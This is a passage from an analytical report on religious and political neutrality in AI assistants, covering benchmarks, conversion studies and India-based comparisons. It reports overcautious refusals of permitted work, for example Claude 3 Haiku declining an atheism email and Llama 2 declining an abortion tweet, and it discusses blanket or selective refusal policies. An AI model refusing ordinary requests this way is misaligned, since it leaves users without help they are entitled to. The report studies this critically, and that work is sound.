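This catches problems such as a sneering adjective, which a count of paragraphs would miss. But a refusal can get a perfect score because it favours nobody. Stray and colleagues make this point about Westwood's test, and it applies equally to an answer bland enough to offend no one. A reader who sees one answer at a time also can't tell that the assistant refused the same request about another party or faith.

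### How many views an answer covers

The Overton window is the range of opinions that a public treats as reasonable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that window a model's answer represents. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each wrote their views on some of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements and rated answers from eight models. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represented their views.

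For a question x, the coverage of model M is:

coverage(M, x) = viewpoints that M's answer represents ÷ viewpoints in the window

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. On gun control, for example, participants held six distinct viewpoints, so an answer that represented only the supporters of stricter laws and a small group with a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The same answer would score 0.66 on this version, because those two groups made up about two-thirds of the participants.

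The models averaged 0.39, and combining the best answers from all eight would have scored only 0.69. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical answer that represented only the largest group on each question. The researchers suspect that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them.

The formula gives a plain refusal a score of roughly zero, since hardly anyone would feel that it represents their view. This makes coverage a useful complement to slant ratings. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, although Westwood's raters had ranked it the second most slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). They compared only seven models, so a correlation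 of that size could easily be chance. The two scores clearly measure different things, but improving one may not harm the other.

An assistant can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a second measure, validity, which is the share of the views in an answer that real people support. Suppose Hindus in a town hold five views about whether widows should remarry, and an assistant describes ten views, including four of those five. Its coverage is 4/5, but its validity is only 4/10.

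The range of views an assistant covers also depends on what the user has told it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models represented fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A woman who mentions going to Mass might therefore get an answer about IVF that covers fewer views, without asking for that.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging an answer by whether people on each side think it treats their view fairly. The paper argues that never changing anyone's mind would be a bad goal, because a model trained to leave users' opinions unchanged would have to withhold good arguments. Wikipedia has a similar policy, under which editors look for wording that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views. Some professional mediators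 likewise describe themselves as "multi-partial", meaning that they favour everyone equally, which is close to even-handed participation.

Stray and colleagues turned this into a formula and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s_1(x, y) and s_2(x, y) be the approval that two opposing sides give to answer y to question x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P(x) be the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that cannot be beaten: no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

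y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s_1(x, y) − s_2(x, y)|

This is called maximum equal approval. The formula uses the frontier to exclude an answer that both sides dislike equally, and the gap to exclude a speech for one side, which would otherwise qualify because no other answer would please that side as much.

The study covered 20 disputed American issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each, for 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their own position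 on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | On the Pareto frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (written by GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
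| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

Grok's answer and the balanced answer each had a gap of 0.01 between conservative and liberal approval, but both groups liked the balanced answer more, by 0.08 on average. Measuring neutrality by the gap alone would miss this difference. Grok's default was on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

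GPT's default answers often reached the frontier because few others pleased liberals as much, but liberal approval was 0.12 higher than conservative approval. The same model also wrote the balanced answers, so it leaned liberal even though it could state the conservative case. Changing its instructions raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03.

Conservatives and liberals rated balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers that argued their own side, which they rated 0.74 and 0.75 respectively. This small gap may ease a worry that a company might have, that users will leave a balanced assistant for one that agrees with them. Agreement with a different statement, "This AI response is fair", was no more than 2% lower on average for balanced answers, which suggests that many people would rather read their own side's case but still recognise a fair answer.

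Abortion was the main exception. Balanced answers on it lost 26% of approval among conservatives, compared with 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". For someone who believes abortion kills a child, presenting both sides may already concede too much. Abortion is probably the closest the study comes to a religious dispute, and the result suggests that people will accept balance less readily on questions of faith than on taxes.

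People approved less of answers to angry or loaded questions than of answers to neutral ones. Some complaints were about single phrases, as when Claude called one position on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". The default answers also leaned different ways on different issues, and most of them pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

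### What approval leaves out

All the participants were American, and every issue had exactly two sides. The formula can handle more sides, but somebody has to choose them. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that divides a population into k positions and guarantees a place to any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the people. With five positions, a group would need a fifth of the population. Muslims were about 14% of Indians in the 2011 census, so a view that only Muslims shared would have no guaranteed place. Guaranteeing a place to a view that only Sikhs shared would take nearly 60 positions, far too many for a readable answer. The method works better when it starts from a population narrower than the whole country, which could be Sikhs for a question about Sikh practice.

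Equal approval protects a group well once it counts as a side, because its approval has the same weight as the majority's. OpenAI's 2025 rule, by contrast, gave each view attention partly in proportion to its acceptance. Stray and colleagues use this equal weighting to answer critics who say that formal equality preserves the advantage of the powerful. They add that the two sides often disagree about which of them has the power. But they accept that equal approval may sometimes be the wrong target, and their reply applies only to groups that already count as sides.

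Approval also doesn't show that an answer is true, which is why the researchers chose value questions. They expect an answer with misleading claims to lose the approval of the side it misrepresents. This is plausible when each side knows the facts, but less reliable when both sides share a mistake or neither knows much about a third party. For example, an American liberal and an American conservative could both approve of an answer that gets Jain fasting wrong.

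The study did not test refusals separately, so nobody can say how they would do. A curt refusal might well get equal approval from both sides, but at a level low enough to keep it off the frontier. On abortion it could conceivably do better, since some conservatives disliked even a balanced answer. The answers were also limited to about 150 words, so the results may not apply to a long conversation.

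### Tests of how models treat religions

Most of these tests rely on the division between liberals and conservatives. Stray and colleagues found that even in the United States, this division fits opinions on the death penalty and labour unions poorly. None of the tests compares how an assistant treats different religions. Studies of religion in India have mostly measured stereotypes and visibility, which are related to even-handedness but not the same.

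In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, then compared the characters' religions and castes with the census. Hindus would feature in about four in five stories if the model matched the census, but their share was well above that. The model also overrepresented dominant castes. Asking it for more variety reduced these biases only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, but the study shows a bias that a paired test would miss. An assistant might write an excellent story about a Muslim wedding whenever a user asked for one, yet leave Muslims out of nearly every story when the user didn't mention religion.

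*BharatBBQ* (2025), by Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, tests stereotypes in English and seven Indian languages, with nearly 393,000 questions on religion, caste, gender and other categories. The method comes from an American test called BBQ. Suppose a Hindu and a Muslim are in a shop when some money goes missing, and the question is who took it. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and answering that the Muslim did relies on a stereotype. Other versions of the story reveal the thief, so declining to answer is a mistake. This is a more sensible way to score answers than treating every refusal alike.

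The models showed biases in all the languages, and these were often stronger in Indian languages than in English. An assistant that passes an English test may therefore still treat people unfairly in Tamil or Bengali. *IndiCASA* (2025) tested several downloadable models with 2,575 sentences about Indian social groups and found that religious bias was generally lower than other kinds, especially bias about disability. The researchers thought this might be because developers worldwide have worked to reduce religious bias. If so, caste may have received less attention because it matters less to developers outside South Asia.

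A paired test of religions would be harder to write than one of Republicans and Democrats, who have obvious counterparts such as their presidential candidates. A joke about Krishna could be paired with one about Jesus, whom Christians worship, or one about Muhammad, whom Muslims revere but do not worship, and the right choice is less obvious. A tester could avoid some of this difficulty by asking about ordinary believers, whose weddings, quarrels and doubts are easier to compare.

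### Three invented assistants

An invented example shows how the tests differ. A tester writes 100 questions about disputes within a religion, such as "May a Hindu parent forbid a child to marry outside the faith?" Each question comes in a Hindu, a Muslim and a Christian version, which makes 300 requests. For simplicity, believers in each faith are divided among four views on every question.

The uniform refuser declines all 300 requests. The selective refuser answers all 100 Hindu versions but declines the Muslim and Christian versions of 60 questions. The uniform helper answers everything. When an assistant answers, it fairly describes three of the four views and favours none. Believers rate the responses about their own faith, giving 0.70 to an answer and 0.30 to a refusal.

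| Test | Uniform refuser | Selective refuser | Uniform helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same treatment for all three faiths | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Refusals | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Average slant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average coverage | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Approval from Hindus, Muslims, Christians | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |

The slant rating can't distinguish the three assistants, because no single answer or refusal favours anyone. A paired test that checks only for the same treatment detects the selective refuser, but the uniform refuser scores perfectly on it. The refusal rate and the coverage score both reveal the uniform refuser, as does its approval, which is equal across groups but far below the helper's.

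The averages don't show whom the selective refuser turns down. Another assistant might decline all three versions of 40 questions, perhaps because they mention violence. It would also have a refusal rate of 40% and a coverage of 0.45 but would treat the faiths alike on every question. To tell the two apart, the tester has to compare the versions of each question or report the results for each faith separately.

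The uniform helper passes the paired test and has the best score on everything else, but its coverage is 0.75 because it always leaves out one view. This may not matter much if the missing view belongs to a different group each time, but if it always belongs to the women who want their religion's rules to change, the assistant fails those women in all three religions even though it treats Hindus, Muslims and Christians equally.

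## What carries over from a state to an assistant

If an assistant helps a Hindu more than a Muslim, a paired test counts that as a fault, which assumes that the assistant owes both the same treatment. A state owes its citizens equal treatment partly because it taxes them, can imprison them and is hard to leave. A company that sells an assistant has much less power over its customers, so its duty to be neutral may be weaker than a state's, or may have a different basis.

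Fisher and colleagues take their definitions of neutrality from writing about states and also apply them to private developers, without arguing at length that they should apply. The comparisons below with Indian schools and family law, and the use of principled distance as a rule for assistants, are this report's own, so no published work has tested them.

### Which differences matter

The Uttar Pradesh government could order madrasas to close, while an assistant can only decline to help. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether a company can still coerce people through the values it builds in. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced her, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers.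 But if using that assistant has become the standard way to shop, she has been coerced. Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned, since switching is pointless if every assistant refuses.

A few companies do dominate the market. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that OpenAI's GPT models hold about 77% of it. But opening a competitor's assistant takes a minute, so a large market share doesn't prove that users can't switch. The similarity between assistants may be the bigger problem. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how often models bring religion into their answers to everyday ethical questions. The average was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most models were close to 0.1. A Muslim who thinks that ChatGPT leaves God out of its advice on family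 quarrels would probably find that other assistants do the same.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists four conditions that together make private power most dangerous to people's rights: the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. All four could hold for a pupil whose school has licensed a single assistant, but they don't for someone who downloads a Buddhist meditation app. The duty to be neutral therefore grows with users' dependence, and is much stronger for a dominant general assistant than for a small religious one.

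Nobody has to subscribe to an assistant, so the complaint about paying to spread a faith one rejects mostly disappears. A more important difference is that a state has limited money. When three schools shared a fixed budget, every rupee for school A left less for school C. But an assistant can write a homily for a Catholic and a Friday sermon for a Muslim a second later, which removes the main practical obstacle to helping every side fully. Views still compete for space within a single answer, and the company developing the assistant still has to decide how much to spend on getting Jain doctrine right.

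An assistant can also fit its answer to the person asking. Fisher and colleagues distinguish uniform neutrality, where a model answers a request in about the same way whatever data it has about the user, from reflective neutrality, where each user gets a system that shares their leanings. Reflective neutrality gives users more control, but it may reinforce their biases.

India's separate family laws for marriage are roughly like an assistant that answers each user within that user's faith. A Muslim wife cannot escape her husband's right to a second wife by asking for another law, but a user who gets an answer based on Islam can ask for a secular one in her next message. Answering within a faith is therefore much safer for an assistant than for a state.

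It isn't entirely safe, because people may stop asking. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI tools that help people choose can respect their freedom, partly through personalisation, though self-interested companies could use the same tools to manipulate them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that users may lose the habit of overriding a system that is usually right, even if every option remains available. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) suggests a useful limit, which is that an assistant should not hide disagreement by agreeing with a user's contested claim. If a Catholic asks what the Church teaches and adds that every sensible person accepts it, the assistant should explain the teaching but tell her that many people do not accept it.

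However, AI assistants have more reason than a state official to withhold verdicts, because they reach so many people. Israelsen and colleagues put the weekly users of five leading providers at more than 1.5 billion. Giving all those users consistent answers doesn't prove that the answers are fair. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a model which always appeals to rights, inclusion and harm reduction may be expressing the morality of one time and place, perhaps that of modern universities and technology companies.

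Finally, a state answers to courts and voters. When the Allahabad High Court struck down the Madarsa Act, the Act's defenders appealed and won within eight months. When an assistant refuses a request, the user can rephrase it or complain to the company. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that companies that write constitutions for their models exercise a kind of public authority that no public gave them. Published reasons and appeals make this power less arbitrary, but Abiri thinks they justify only how a company uses the power, not its right to have it.

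*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that reflect many views from shared control over the categories, tests and appeals behind those answers. An assistant could describe Sikh beliefs accurately even if Sikhs had no say in whether its developer classed Sikhism as a separate religion. This lack of accountability is a stronger objection to rules that require more judgement.

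Unlike a secular state, a company is also free to express views of its own. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation rules as expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. The philosopher Matthew Kramer, whom Brown quotes, argues that a company controlling a public forum must nevertheless be neutral. But people use social media to address one another, whereas they mostly use an assistant for help with their own work and thinking, so their dependence on it is a better basis for an assistant's duty than Kramer's idea of a public forum.

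### Traditions or users

Bhargava (2014) describes Indian secularism as balancing the claims of individuals and religious communities. An assistant can face a conflict between these claims when someone is thinking of changing religion.

Israelsen and colleagues sent 20 models messages from a simulated user who said they had held one religious identity all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The messages covered every pair of 14 identities, including atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which made 182 questions per model. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and six people who scored a sample of 28 replies largely agreed with its scores.

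Let J_r be a model's average score when the user wants to join religion r, and L_r its average when the user wants to leave it. With R religions:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J_r − L_r|

A model scores zero if it supports every conversion equally or urges equal caution about all of them. The researchers consider either policy defensible. Both are forms of equidistance, the first with a high level of support and the second with a low one.

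No model scored zero. On average, the models supported joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism more than leaving them. The reverse was true of atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 was the least even. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them. The study used one short message with no follow-up, so real conversations may go differently.

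Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, partly because some religions don't accept new members. Suppose a Buddhist in Mumbai wants to become a Parsi, and a Parsi wants to become a Buddhist. A helpful assistant would tell the Buddhist that most Parsi priests in India do not accept converts, and tell the Parsi where she could learn about Buddhism and what her family might say. Both answers are honest and useful, but the score would make the model look as if it discourages people from becoming Parsis and helps Parsis leave. To treat the two traditions alike, the assistant would have to mislead the Buddhist or discourage the Parsi for no good reason.

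Here users have a stronger claim on the assistant than religions do. A person who gives up her old community for a religion that won't admit her may suffer a great deal, and telling her the entry rules beforehand doesn't harm the religion. Stray likewise measures neutrality by people's approval. The assistant should still describe traditions accurately, mainly because believers and curious outsiders rely on its descriptions.

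Putting users first doesn't justify every difference in how an assistant treats religions. When a Jewish user was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report that leaving was psychologically very hard. A prospective member would want to know that, and Claude should give a similar warning about any group that is as hard to leave. But Claude also brought up the organisation's failed prophecies, which comes closer to judging its beliefs.

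An assistant's answer may affect people other than the user. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. If a user asks for a pamphlet about their Muslim neighbours, those neighbours have a claim to fair treatment even though they aren't in the conversation.

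### Five requests

The table applies the three rules to five requests. Abstention here means staying out of the subject entirely, and principled distance means choosing the response that best protects people's religious liberty and equal standing.

| Request | Abstention | Even-handed participation | Principled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a prayer for a named faith | Declines for every faith | Writes it, as it would for any faith | Writes it, unless the prayer degrades other people |
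| Is a mortgage permitted in Islam? | Declines and suggests a scholar | Gives the main rulings, or the one for the user's school | The same |
| Which religion is true? | Declines | Explains the competing claims without a verdict | The same |
| Is abortion wrong? | Declines | Gives the best arguments on each side without a verdict | The same |
| Help me stop my daughter marrying across caste | Declines | Helps the parent argue against the marriage, and would help the couple argue for it | Declines to argue from caste, but helps the parent talk to her daughter |

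An assistant that writes a prayer is not itself praying. Older models sometimes abstained from this kind of task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records that Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, declined to write an email encouraging atheism, saying that it did not promote "particular religious or non-religious beliefs". The stated policy was even-handed, but the user did not get the email.

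A helpful assistant still has to write for the user's own faith. Chao treats "tradition-flattening", such as giving a Catholic the advice a Baptist would want, as a distinct kind of failure. A Catholic who wants a prayer for her dead father may want to ask God to have mercy on his soul, which many Protestants would leave out. An assistant that gave every believer the same vague prayer would treat them identically but serve few of them well.

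Most Muslim scholars hold that interest is forbidden, which rules out an ordinary mortgage. Islamic banks often buy a house and resell it to the customer at a higher price, paid in instalments. In 1999 the European Council for Fatwa and Research allowed Muslims in Europe to take an ordinary mortgage on a home if they had no such alternative, though other scholars disagreed. An assistant can report all this without deciding whether interest is wrong. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* recommends that such an answer clearly state which scholarly authority it relies on.

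If the assistant doesn't know a school's ruling, it should say so under any of the three rules. *Sacred or Synthetic?* used its 960 questions to test whether models decline to answer when they should, as well as whether they answer correctly. An assistant may decline because it lacks knowledge or because it is staying neutral, and it should tell the user which.

Under all three rules, an assistant declines to say which religion is true. Bhargava's reason is that even a true religion has no special claim on the state. Under abstention, the assistant also declines to explain the religions, though a person choosing one needs that explanation.

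An assistant can easily judge between religions by accident. Israelsen and colleagues quote Gemini 3.1 Pro's reply to a Hindu, which describes becoming a Bahá'í as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The reply takes the Bahá'í view of the move, although it sounds kind to both religions. Bahá'ís teach that their faith continues and fulfils earlier ones, and many Hindus would deny that theirs needs fulfilling.

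*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scores replies about abortion from 0 (arguing that it should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (arguing that it should be legal in all cases). It counts only what the assistant endorses in its own voice. If a user wants a ban with no exceptions and the assistant argues for an exception to save the mother's life, the reply scores 2 or 3, because it still supports a strict ban. A balanced explanation and a reply that declines to take a side both score 5, so the score doesn't measure how much a reply helps the user.

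An assistant can't decide the abortion question from principled distance alone, because the two sides disagree about who counts as an equal. Opponents of abortion include the fetus, while many defenders think a woman cannot be an equal citizen without control of her own body. The assistant would have to settle that dispute before it could say which answer protects equality.

**The marriage.** People of different castes are equal citizens under India's constitution, and adults may marry across caste. Under all three rules, an assistant would refuse to help a mother threaten the couple, lock up her daughter or file a false police report. The rules differ on whether it should help her write a lawful, persuasive letter arguing that the man's caste makes him unsuitable.

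Under even-handed participation, the assistant writes the parent's letter and would write the daughter's reply with equal care. But the parent may control the money and the house, so equal help won't make them equally powerful. Ambedkar argued in 1936 that intermarriage was the real remedy for caste, because marrying only within one's caste keeps the castes apart. Under principled distance, the assistant therefore declines to make the argument from caste. It can still ask what worries the parent, help her say she fears the relatives' reaction, and discuss any evidence that the man is violent or dishonest.

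*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) warns that personalised AI advisers may turn structural injustices into individual challenges and so help domination continue. An assistant would do this if it knew the mother was upper-caste and coached her on how to "manage" her daughter. The paper's remedies include prioritising non-domination and letting the public contest the adviser's norms.

A Parsi mother who wants her daughter to marry a Parsi is a harder case. She too wants a marriage within a group that people mostly enter by birth, but her reason may be that the community is very small. A developer could allow her letter because it doesn't rank anyone as inferior, but many upper-caste parents would also claim that they only want to preserve their customs. Laborde's objection applies here, since a developer can always find a rule that fits the answers it already prefers. The developer should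 at least have the assistant refuse a Parsi's letter that calls outsiders impure, and help a Dalit mother who fears that her son's upper-caste in-laws will attack him.

Even-handed participation and principled distance thus agree on most of these requests. Abstention differs from both on nearly all of them, unless it means withholding only the assistant's verdict. Abstention is then compatible with even-handed participation, and the main remaining dispute is about the marriage.

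### The teacher and the assistant

Article 28 lets a wholly state-funded school teach about religions but not instill belief in any of them. An assistant that explains why Catholics oppose abortion, and why others disagree, does something similar. Both the teacher and the assistant can describe a belief sympathetically and in detail, as long as they don't urge anyone to accept it.

The parallel between a teacher and an assistant breaks down when the user makes the request. Pupils have to attend and don't choose the lesson, so a teacher may not lead them in prayer. An adult who asks an assistant for a prayer has already decided to pray, and writing it puts no pressure on her. The school rule therefore supports a ban on unrequested religious persuasion, but not a refusal to write prayers or sermons. A children's assistant in a classroom is much more like the teacher, and a school might reasonably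 apply the stricter rule to it.

Like a teacher, an assistant may grade essays as well as explain a subject. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models that are extremely neutral when answering questions do not stay neutral when acting as judges. Suppose a college uses an assistant both to explain the abortion debate and to grade students' essays on it. The assistant could give a perfectly balanced explanation but consistently give lower marks to essays on one side. A rule that covers only its answers would not address the bias in its grading.

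A syllabus can also mislead by omission. A school that mentioned religion only in lessons on funerals would give pupils a distorted idea of how believers live. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* reports a similar pattern in models, which tend to mention religion where secular answers are lacking, for example on what happens after death, but seldom in advice about daily life. The remedy is less obvious for an assistant than for a school, because an atheist who asks how to apologise to her sister doesn't want scripture. The assistant could wait for a sign that religion matters to the user, or briefly offer a religious perspective where many people would expect one.

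### The minority school and the religious deployment

A school run by a religious minority can take state money and keep its religious character, though the state requires competent teaching. A diocese that builds a Catholic assistant on a company's general model is in a similar position, because the company supplies the costly part and the diocese decides what the assistant teaches.

The Indian arrangement suggests conditions for such a deployment:

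| Minority school | Religious assistant |
|---|---|
| The state may not refuse aid because a minority runs the school | The company offers the model to every faith, and to atheists, on the same terms |
| The state sets standards for teachers and buildings | The company sets standards for facts and emergencies |
| The school keeps its religious character | The religious body chooses the doctrine and tone |
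| Pupils don't have to attend religious instruction without consent | Users know whose doctrine they are getting and can leave |

An essay published by AI and Faith goes further, arguing that an adviser that declares its commitments is more honest than one that claims to be neutral. It cites Buddhist, Stoic and Christian assistants as early examples. The argument is persuasive for spiritual advice, where a user may want a committed adviser, but less so as a standard for every assistant, because a Sikh who needs help with a tax form shouldn't have to choose a philosophy first.

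Fisher and colleagues describe a similar idea, neutrality through diversity, in which people choose among many systems with different leanings. This depends on users knowing what those leanings are, so they propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a system's biases and their likely sources. They admit that this diversity does not exist yet and that social and economic barriers may keep some views out.

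Those barriers should be lower for assistants than for schools. A faith too small to fill a school, like those Justice Breyer worried about, could still write a page of instructions for a general model. But the model may know little about that faith, and the instructions won't supply all the missing knowledge.

The parallel is weakest where the user has no choice of assistant. A woman who disagrees with her church can close its app and ask a general assistant, but a patient in the church's hospital may have only the hospital's assistant, and a label on the screen doesn't give her an alternative. A company could require such an assistant to tell users when it withholds an option for religious reasons, much as Article 28 requires consent to religious instruction.

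### The case for and against each rule

Abstention appeals most to people who distrust the company behind the assistant. Nobody elected that company to explain Islam to a billion people, and abstaining gives it the least room to favour anyone. But the burden falls on users with the fewest other places to ask, and the recorded refusals can look petty. In an example from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Meta's Llama 2 declined to write a tweet in favour of legal abortion but told the user that it respected their opinion.

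Even-handed participation leaves the decision to the user. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes an argument about AI alignment in general that also supports this approach. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values conflict and no single standard ranks them. If Berlin is right, a system that has to act must weigh the values somehow, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. The paper objects that asking a person about each decision doesn't scale. But in a conversation the user is already there, so an assistant can explain what each choice sacrifices and let her choose.

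This works poorly when someone else bears the sacrifice, as the daughter does in the caste example. Neuman also notes that formally identical treatment can preserve unequal starting conditions. A defender of equal treatment can reply that the weaker side often gains more from equal help because it has fewer other places to get help. That is probably true of many requests, but not of one meant to keep someone subordinate.

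Principled distance takes account of people who aren't in the conversation. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a similar position in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They would let assistants adapt to local customs and present the range of reasonable views on most value questions, provided the assistants meet fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They list marital segregation by caste among the widely held values that an AI should not endorse.

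Critics may answer that this lets a company in California impose its morality on a family in Tamil Nadu. A developer that refuses the caste letter on grounds of equality could later refuse a Catholic's homily against abortion for the same reason. Steingrüber and Baum quote a warning from Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling that aligning AI with one moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". The objection is serious because the people affected can't vote the company out.

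Kazeev and Phan reply that their floor is less arbitrary than it looks, because each part of it has an external benchmark. Whether a claim is accurate, for example, doesn't depend on what a population prefers. This helps with false claims and bribery but not with their own caste example, because a parent can write a competent, truthful and lawful letter against her daughter's marriage. To rule that letter out, Kazeev and Phan need the principle that people of every caste are equals, which is a good principle but is a value, not an external benchmark.

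A better reply is that every rule needs limits that someone has to choose, though this doesn't justify any particular limit. An abstaining assistant needs a list of subjects to avoid, while an even-handed one has to decide which views count as sides and would presumably refuse some requests, such as a parent's request for help planning a kidnapping. So all three approaches rely on the company's values, but principled distance does so more often.

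A company can reduce the danger by keeping its limits few and specific. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. For the caste letter, this would mean a public rule that the assistant doesn't argue for excluding people because of the caste they were born into. An Indian user could read the rule, test it with the castes reversed, and dispute it.

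A vote on the limits would not remove the problem. Steingrüber and Baum note that any vote needs rules, such as who may take part, and that some people could reasonably reject them. They also worry that everyone might agree on too little to guide an assistant. A worldwide vote might well ban assistants from helping with kidnapping but leave the letter undecided. In India, someone would have to decide how much weight to give Dalits, who are a minority of voters but have the most at stake.
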